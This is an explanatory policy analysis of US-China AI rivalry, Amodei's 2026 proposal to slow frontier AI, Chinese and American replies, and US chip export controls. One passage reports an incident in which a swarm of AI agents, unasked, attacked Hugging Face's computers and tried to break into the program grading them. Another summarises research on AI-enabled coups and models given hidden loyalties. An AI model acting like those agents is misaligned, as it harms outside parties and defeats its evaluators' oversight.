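China would have to give up much more under Amodei's terms than under Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner would leave the Communist Party in charge at home, while Amodei would require it to abandon methods it uses to keep power. In a January essay, Amodei also wrote that democracies should use AI to help their intelligence services weaken autocracies from within. An official in Beijing who read that essay might well doubt an American promise of non-interference.

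Such a promise is harder to believe because the United States would make it when it was strongest, and China would have no way to punish the United States for later breaking it. A better offer might give China something it could keep, such as its own advanced chips, but this would reduce the lead that had persuaded China to negotiate. Neither author explains how inspectors would check China's side of the bargain. A wide lead makes cheating less rewarding, since a country two years behind needs a long time to catch up, but it does not reveal a secret project.

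The present lead is also much shorter than the plan requires. If the United States is six to nine months ahead and uses six months for safety work, its lead shrinks to at most three months.

In his June speech, Bessent said China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, according to Guancha's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), a Chinese news report. China did agree to a dialogue, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes exchanges on testing models and reporting serious incidents, with no commitment to slow development. At its present size, the US lead may have helped bring China to talks, but it has not led China to hold back on developing AI.

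### Whether better models bring dominance

To turn a good model into power, a country needs factories, electricity, trained soldiers and businesses that use the model well. China already has some of these, and Brookings notes its strength in robotics and industrial automation. Private investment in AI in 2025 was much higher in the United States, at nearly $286 billion, than in China, at $12.4 billion, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money. Military superiority also does not guarantee that a country gets what it wants, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

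Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the claim of dominance, because a weaker country that can destroy its enemy's cities is difficult to coerce. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome this by finding submarines, sabotaging missiles with tiny drones and mass-producing interceptors. Amodei says nuclear deterrence may still work but considers it too risky to rely on. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects conflicting expert views on whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all or would mainly spread destructive abilities to more people.

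Aschenbrenner's reply to the factory problem is that AI would solve robotics, and robots could then build more factories. That may happen eventually, but his plan works only if it happens during the lead, which would last about two years.

This objection weakens the case for racing because it applies to a lead by either country. If a two-year lead would not let the United States dominate China, it would probably not let China dominate the United States either, so slowing down would be less dangerous. Repression inside China remains a worry, but an American lead would not by itself prevent it.

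It is also hard to tell when anyone has won. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* points out that the space race had clear milestones, such as reaching orbit and landing on the Moon, while AI development has no definite end. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, rejects the idea of a single race and describes two contests with different rules and stakes. Aschenbrenner's deal depends on both sides recognizing at some point that the United States will win. If that point is unclear, China has reason to keep going in the hope of catching up.

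### An AI that nobody controls

Tegmark's main objection to the entente plan is that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He calls the competition a suicide race because both sides lose if the first AGI escapes control, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He argues that the plan makes the problem worse because scaling quickly leaves less time to solve it.

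Aschenbrenner and Amodei also take loss of control seriously. They reply that a lead provides time for safety work, and that a close race would leave none. Amodei adds that arguments for inevitable disaster rest on hidden assumptions about how AI systems form goals, and that careful developers can reduce the danger. Both replies depend on the leader using its time for safety, but a government that regards every month of its lead as a military asset will be reluctant to give up any of it.

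Much of the disagreement is about which danger is greater. Suppose hurrying lowers the chance of lasting autocratic dominance by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of losing control of AI by 10. Hurrying is then worthwhile only if autocratic dominance is more than half as bad as losing control. If hurrying raises the chance of losing control by 2 points instead, it is worthwhile if dominance is more than a tenth as bad. Amodei and Tegmark could agree that both outcomes would be terrible and still reach opposite conclusions, because Tegmark thinks continuing to scale quickly would probably lead to loss of control.

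Tegmark would instead allow "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control and use for specific goals, and forbid AGI until its makers can show that it is safe. He compares this to the approval of drugs and jet engines. In a later comment, he says the United States and China could both begin without a treaty, because American leaders do not want an American company to build something that removes them from power, and the Communist Party does not want a Chinese company to do so either. Once both countries had acted at home, he says, they could press others to follow.

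This is the high-risk case in the worked example, where each country holds back regardless of what the other does. Both governments would have to believe the danger is that high, and Bessent evidently does not, since he worries more about a Chinese lead than about safety. Regulators would also need a workable way to distinguish a powerful tool from an AGI, which becomes harder as companies give their tools more independence.

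### Abuse of power at home

A democracy with an overwhelming lead could also use AI against its own citizens. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group, such as the leaders of an AI company or an elected government, could seize power. AI workers could replace the people whose cooperation coups have needed until now, and developers could give models hidden loyalties. A group could also keep the strongest AI capabilities for itself. This last risk is a problem for the entente strategy, which relies on keeping the best systems in few hands.

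Amodei accepts much of this. His January list of possible abusers puts democracies second, after the Chinese Communist Party, and AI companies fourth, including by implication his own. He says democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would prohibit mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own citizens, and in June he called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. He also wants courts and legislatures to oversee such weapons, and AI companies to face closer scrutiny.

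These rules would help, but the governments that gain most from the technology would have to pass and enforce them. If a country builds powerful systems before it adopts safeguards, the people who control those systems may be strong enough to block the safeguards. The case for preferring a democratic lead is therefore much stronger if the safeguards are in place before the lead becomes large.

### Whether the strategy makes China race

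Chinese officials could object to a plan for American military superiority even if they had no wish to rule the world. Tegmark says that pursuing the entente strategy virtually guarantees that China will race too. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, said at a conference in Malaysia that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," and gave this as the reason for China's commitment to AI leadership, according to NDTV Profit. He also accused Washington of turning AI into a weapon and threatened to retaliate using China's control of rare earths, metals needed in much advanced technology.

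Gao does not speak for the government, whose language is milder. In May 2026 the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China and the United States, as major AI powers, should promote AI's development and governance together. Guancha, however, accused Bessent of spouting nonsense in its headline on his June speech. It also reported that China had announced export restrictions on ten American entities, including two rare-earth companies, the day before he spoke. China can retaliate against countries that try to cut it off.

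In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei responded to the worry about racing. He said that if the United States and China are level at every stage, it will make sense for both to keep advancing the technology, and nothing will restrain either of them. A clear lead, he argued, would give one side room to be careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues' result that states compete less when the gap is wide supports his argument. But the United States would first have to widen its lead, and China has the most reason to hurry while that is happening.

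Talk of a race may have effects even before any government changes its strategy. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that such talk, like a real race, could encourage developers to cut corners. If each government hears the other announce a race, it may decide that restraint is pointless and fund its own developers, and each can then cite the other's spending as proof of a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) disputes that China is racing for superintelligence and warns that American rhetoric could bring such a race about. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, describes technology companies promoting the story in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who used the threat of Chinese dominance to argue against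 safety regulation.

Rhetoric does not fully explain the rivalry between the United States and China, which would exist without any talk of superintelligence. Years before the American chip controls and the entente essays, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves noted that China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership in AI. But aiming to lead an industry is different from rushing to build superintelligence first, and American officials who treat the two as the same give Beijing a reason to adopt the more dangerous aim.

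## The 2026 proposal to slow down and the replies from Beijing and Washington

Amodei had argued since 2024 that democracies must stay ahead of China. In September 2026 he proposed that they also slow down, and Washington and Beijing replied within two days. Their replies are among the few official reactions to a concrete plan for slowing frontier AI, although the plan came from the head of a company and neither government had adopted it.

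### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 essay

The objection about China became common in the spring of 2023. In an open letter that March, the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to include every key developer and to be verifiable by outsiders, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. No leading developer stopped. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, replied to the proposal that a six-month pause would simply benefit China.

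Amodei also thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense, but for a different reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little from them during a pause. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. As recently as January 2026, he made the objection about China himself, arguing that slowing down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*.

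Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first was recursive self-improvement, which he says has made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, and the targets had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to break into the program that was grading them, and some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is well documented, but the forecast is his own judgement.

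### Three steps, with China last

In the first step of Amodei's proposal, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and would examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". The steps need not come in strict order.

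The third step of Amodei's plan has four levels, which rise from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to Aditya Sinha's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei models it on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he considers an agreement on a global pause "unlikely".

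China would lose little under the first level, since it has no obvious interest in helping terrorists make a pathogen. *Silly* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes Amodei as hoping that Trump and Xi would agree on such a ban when they met later in September. The post objects that nobody could detect a violation because AI work happens behind firewalls, whereas even 1950s instruments could detect a nuclear test. This objection is sound for a secret military laboratory but weaker for the models that Chinese companies publish, because anyone can download them and test whether they help with dangerous biology.

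China would give up far more by accepting a speed limit. Amodei himself expects it to be "very difficult" because of the military value of faster progress. Compliance would also be harder to check. Countries can count missiles by satellite, but Sinha points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around limits on what goes into training. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a discussion recorded in mid-September, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure where the frontier is, though he still preferred pacing to a pause.

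Evaluators inside the companies could observe things that satellites cannot, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment about the pace of development. But a deal with China would require each government to trust the evaluators in the other country's companies. Beijing has no reason to trust evaluators whom Anthropic invited, and Washington would have the same problem with any whom the Communist Party had approved.

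Amodei wants to stop China from overtaking in the meantime by restricting its access to chips and American models. He asks Washington to block sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, to stop smuggling, and to prevent Chinese companies from using chips remotely in data centres abroad. He also wants penalties for distilling American models. TechRadar quotes him as saying that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to pace AI development.

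### How much delay a lead can buy

Amodei writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well. If China does not slow down, that time has to come from the American lead, which may or may not be long enough.

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its normal speed, while the rival continues at full speed. The gap shrinks by 1 − s months every month, so the rival catches up after L/(1 − s) months. By then the leader has fallen behind its own normal schedule by

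(1 − s) × L/(1 − s) = L months.

The total delay is therefore L, whatever s is. With a lead of six months, a United States running at half speed would stay ahead of China for 12 months and gain six months of delay. At three-quarters speed, it would stay ahead for 24 months but still gain only six months of delay. A milder slowdown lets the United States stay ahead for longer, but it adds no extra time for safety work.

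The measured lead of six to nine months would thus allow a slowdown of the same length, and only if the United States gave up the whole lead. Adding two months for models that American companies use internally before release still brings the total to less than a year. Amodei also does not want to give up the whole lead. If the United States kept three months of a six-month lead, it could slow down for three months.

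A delay of a year or two is possible only if China slows down too. If the American lead is L and China's cut in speed is a fraction k of the American cut, the delay is L/(1 − k). For example, if the United States cuts its speed by 50 per cent and China cuts its own by 25 per cent, k is one half, and a six-month lead allows a delay of 12 months. The table shows how large China's cut has to be for longer delays.

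| Delay wanted | China's cut as a share of the American cut, with a 6-month lead | With a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 25% |
| 2 years | 75% | 63% |
| 5 years | 90% | 85% |

The calculation is the same whether China slows because it agrees to, runs short of chips, or has less American work to learn from. On these figures, anything that holds China back lets the United States slow down for longer. Asking the United States to slow down therefore fits well with asking it to widen its lead, although Sinha finds the two demands contradictory. The problem arises at the third step, where Amodei needs China's consent.

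ChinaTalk is more optimistic about an American slowdown without an agreement, because Chinese developers gain so much from following American ones. They distill models, copy methods that others have proved, train on similar data and read what American researchers publish. The article considers two policies. One restricts what companies may use, such as compute or AI that automates research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it. Each further step in ability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might think. If a company's compute normally quadruples every year and progress depends on compute alone, giving up half of it causes a one-time delay of six months, after which the company progresses at its usual speed.

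The other policy makes companies hold finished models back longer for testing. If following the Americans saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies delay each release by six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from each new model, and the gap may hardly change. But ChinaTalk acknowledges that this is not pacing, because models keep improving inside the companies. The delay would do little to prevent accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation.

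Recursive self-improvement makes all these figures less certain because they assume progress at a constant normal speed. If China reached the self-improving stage without slowing down, it could pull ahead quickly once it had caught up. The present lead could allow a short American slowdown, but not the delay that Amodei wants unless something also slows China.

### Support from the companies and refusal in Washington

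Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed the essay on Saturday 12 September, the day it appeared. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed within 48 hours. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and added that OpenAI had discussed the matter for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That is a real commitment, but it does not slow a company down. Sinha is unimpressed by the endorsements because none of the three named a rate of progress he would accept.

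Trump rejected the idea on Sunday 13 September. He said he wanted to stay ahead of China and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, as Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. Within three days of the essay, he had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Altman responded indirectly, saying that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

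A Chinese promise to slow down would address only one of Trump's two reasons for refusing. A president who believes the danger is exaggerated has little reason to give up sales or military progress, even if China does the same. Bessent had refused four days before the essay because, he said, China would not pause. If he meant this literally, a verified Chinese slowdown would remove his objection. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the administration to use its planned talks with Beijing to find out whether China would cooperate.

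The administration agreed to the incident channel with China and later backed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but neither measure slows development. The accord, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, recommended steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators.

### What Beijing refused

China's commerce ministry responded on Monday 14 September. It took the essay as more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Stan observes that the ministry treated a personal essay as if it were White House policy. Trump had rejected the slowdown the day before the ministry's remarks appeared in the Global Times. The ministry had more reason to see the chip restrictions as official policy, since the United States already had some in force.

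A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China and accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI with technological barriers, to preserve an American monopoly and to shut China out of the global governance of AI. The phrase came from the newspaper, though Alberto attributes it to Xi Jinping. Editorials in the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, are weaker evidence of what China's leaders would accept than a statement by Xi would be.

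The newspaper also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called the proposal inappropriate, groundless and hostile. He argued that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet openly seeks to widen the American lead by denying China chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as a technology that decides national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". On that view, Beijing has no reason to treat a proposal from Anthropic as independent safety advice.

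These replies mainly concern the chip restrictions, the American lead and Anthropic's motives. The editorial warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing sees no danger. None of the quoted replies rejects or offers to accept an equal slowdown under which China could buy chips, and nobody in the American government had proposed one.

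Dropping the chip restrictions from the plan would remove the clearest grievance but not all of them. Chinese suspicion of Anthropic's motives predates the September essay. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), published on 17 June, interpreted an Anthropic report as a call to slow or temporarily pause frontier research. It pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing only days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion. Gao Wen's statement in December that development is paramount was also closer to a refusal on principle, though Gao is an adviser and does not decide policy.

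The September replies are good evidence that Beijing rejects a slowdown combined with chip denial, but much weaker evidence of how it would respond to an equal bargain. To learn more, Washington would have to offer a mutual limit and make some chip restrictions depend on China's compliance.

Amodei has moved the other way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he wants the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay whatever China does, China cannot earn relief from them by slowing down. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He would instead use the threat of throttling to obtain a mutual deal. Such a threat can work only if Washington is prepared to drop it when China complies.

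Two other writers think Amodei should have addressed China differently. In a reader's letter, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci says it is unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. He would stress what both countries stand to lose. He cites a study which found that negative portrayals of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, though he admits that it did not cover political leaders. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, argues that China has to become properly afraid of AI. This agrees with the race models, in which a follower that sees little danger keeps racing even when the leader stops. But the fear would have to come from evidence that Chinese officials trust, and an essay that also calls for their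 country to fall further behind is a poor way to present it.

### Too weak, or too convenient

Part 2 is mainly about American law. Amodei proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In September such a limit was the third level of a possible deal with China, and he now wants one in the United States too. He says little about China beyond welcoming the incident channel and defending chip controls. On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Part 2's answer to the objection as being that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills on chip controls for this purpose.

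Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers this too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he notes that Amodei hopes to make the risks "very small" but seldom mentions international coordination. Lifland believes that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead can provide. The table above supports his reasoning, since China would have to slow down nine-tenths as much as the United States for a five-year delay with a six-month lead.

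Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing and try to slow China by other means. The pause would use up some of the American lead, so the plan depends on the United States reaching a deal, or giving up on one, within a few months.

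Amodei answers that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He promises to stop if he comes to believe otherwise. Much of the dispute is about how long it will take to learn to control very capable systems. Chip controls and a modest slowdown might provide nearly enough time if the work takes one or two years. If it takes a decade, no plausible lead would be enough, and an agreement with China would be necessary.

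Other critics think the plan serves Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's worry is sincere but points out that his company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic and that the company can revise any part that gets in its way. He particularly doubts the evaluators, who owe their access to Anthropic and may hope for a well-paid job there. Banks accept supervisors because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf thinks Anthropic's evaluators are closer to the auditors who failed to stop the fraud at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. David Sacks similarly complains that the evaluation group METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic.

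Sinha sees a gap in the theory that Anthropic wants to capture its regulators. The Pentagon, once a customer, blacklisted the company in March 2026, and companies do not usually capture a government that is punishing them. Amodei also partly answers Karpf's objection in Part 2. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, and he wants legal requirements for audits and embedded evaluators. He rejects Sacks's view that liability for harm is enough by itself, and the Hugging Face incident supports him on this. Sacks expects companies to behave because accidents cost them money, but the agents attacked an outside company, whose losses would not drive away OpenAI's customers. A court can also award damages only after the harm is done.

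Access remains a problem. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not let evaluators see everything that employees can, partly to protect trade secrets. If American evaluators cannot get full access to American companies that invited them, inspectors acting for a rival government would find it much harder to get it.

Mowshowitz also questions whether China is the main obstacle to a pause. In refusing to pause, Amodei seems to assume that the United States would be pausing alone. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, and suspects that he would not. In that case, Amodei's refusal would rest mainly on his hopes for AI and his confidence in building it safely, and a promise from Beijing to stop would not change his answer.

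## US chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips away from China while it slows its own AI development. The US has tried to restrict China's access to these chips since October 2022, through rules that it has tightened, loosened and tightened again. The results are the best available evidence of how far withholding chips can hold back China's AI and how Beijing responds.

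### How the controls work

From the start, the US Commerce Department applied a "presumption of denial" to most applications for licences to send advanced AI chips to China, meaning it refused them unless there was a good reason for an exception. American law also covers many chips made abroad, because nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American software or machines. These include the chips that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, orders from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

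The rules sort chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Link speed and memory speed also matter. Link speed is how fast chips exchange data, which is important for training a model on thousands of them. Memory speed is how fast a chip can read its own memory. The table gives rounded figures from Nvidia's specifications.

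| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2,000 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | 2,000 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
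| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Licence possible since January 2026 |

Memory speed matters most when a model is answering users. To produce each piece of text, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them at most 48 times a second and an H20 57 times, although the H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance. Both chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Three non-Chinese companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it.

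Controls on finished chips would achieve little if China could make its own, so the rules also cover chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns, and the Netherlands has never let it ship one to China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines and print a layer in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips. According to the American law firm Holland & Knight (2024), the controls target the production of advanced chips, including processors of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer and storage chips with at least 128 layers.

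Chinese companies can get access to chips in third countries in three ways. They can buy chips for data centres they own there, get chips that local buyers smuggle into China, or rent time on chips over the internet. Renting is the hardest to control because the chip stays with its owner. For years the Commerce Department advised that selling computing time was a service outside its rules, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

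### From the first rule to the diffusion rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, in 2022. It covered chips with both a processing performance of at least 4,800 (in today's TPP) and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and the help Americans could give advanced Chinese chip factories. The stated reasons were China's military modernisation, its nuclear and missile programmes, and its surveillance of its citizens. The rule had no provision for China to regain access by changing its conduct.

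Nvidia soon designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. These chips kept the processing performance of the A100 and H100 but had slower chip-to-chip links, so they needed no licence.

The second rule came a year later. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that it replaced the link speed test with a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 now needed a licence whatever their density, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 needed one if their performance density was high enough. Without the density test, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from many small chips. The government also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries to stop companies from passing chips on to China.

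The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also applied the controls to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. The bureau's stated reason was that these companies might set up data centres abroad to train their models. The government had therefore seen the problem of overseas computing by 2023, but it restricted only the chips that Chinese companies bought, not those they rented. The bureau issued a companion rule on chipmaking machines the same day.

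In December 2024 the US government extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry. This aim was broader than the military purpose given in 2022, and it is hard for Chinese officials to distinguish from an attempt to hold back their economy.

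The Biden administration's last large step, in January 2025, was the AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into three groups. Close allies had almost free access to chips, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo had none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel and Poland, faced national caps on the computing power they could buy. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, compares the rule to wartime rationing. The rule also controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The controls on China stayed in force. The administration also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI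 chips anywhere could break American law, because Huawei might have made them with American technology.

### Selling weaker and older chips to China

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay under the 2023 export limits. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion, mostly in unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the government reversed its decision, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. The US did not require China to change anything about its AI development in exchange.

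In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance, and that the United States would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

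The seller must show that exports will not delay orders from American customers. For any given chip, it can ship to China at most half the number it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must keep out military and other forbidden users. None of these conditions addresses the safety of the models that Chinese companies train or limits how powerful those models can be.

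Permission did not lead to large sales. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter the country. Later that month it reported that Beijing had approved purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. By July, shipments were reportedly still minimal. American conditions on the sales, Beijing's reluctance to allow imports, or both could explain this, so the low sales are not good evidence that Chinese companies no longer wanted the chips.

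### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

By January 2025 Chinese companies were renting computing power abroad on a large scale. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a leading customer of Oracle and Google. He estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

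On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration released a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. It also requires a licence for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because of the risk of diversion. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt from the second requirement if the seller reports the shipments, but not from the first. An American company in Malaysia could therefore import chips for its own use without a licence, but would need one to rent many of them to ByteDance.

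"Significant" means a total TPP of more than 12 million, at one data centre or across several linked to share work, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it based R1, on 2,048 H800 chips for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days. On 750 similar chips, the same training would take about five months. So a company can still train a model of that size without a licence, but it cannot keep up with rivals that use tens of thousands of chips.

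A company could also rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres. This would work for answering users' questions, which separate machines can do independently. Training one large model is much harder to divide because the chips must keep exchanging results. Linking the data centres to train it would bring the total above the limit. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than everyday use. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users.

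The rule applies to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts serving Chinese companies, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those without one by then risk losing access to American chips.

Enforcement depends on foreign data centres finding out who their customers are and who owns those customers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. This would make large undeclared clusters easier to spot, but would not reveal who was renting the chips.

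The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that the Commerce Department previously supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law did not. The department's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. Bessent's Treasury, which handles AI talks with China, therefore helped write a major new restriction on China.

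### How much the controls have limited China

In the spring of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's known large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. Epoch's data covered only a minority of all AI chips, and Chinese companies have reasons to hide what they own, so the true Chinese share could be higher. Epoch also counted clusters by location, so some of the computing power it attributed to other countries was rented by Chinese companies.

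Chinese production has not made up for the American chips that the controls block. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, so Kessler's figure may have been too low. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that the AI chips Huawei made in 2025 had 5 per cent of the total computing power of those Nvidia made. He expected this share to fall to 2 per cent by 2027, because Nvidia was improving its chips and raising its output faster. McGuire supports the controls, but Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, also admitted in June 2025 that the company's chips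 were a generation behind American ones.

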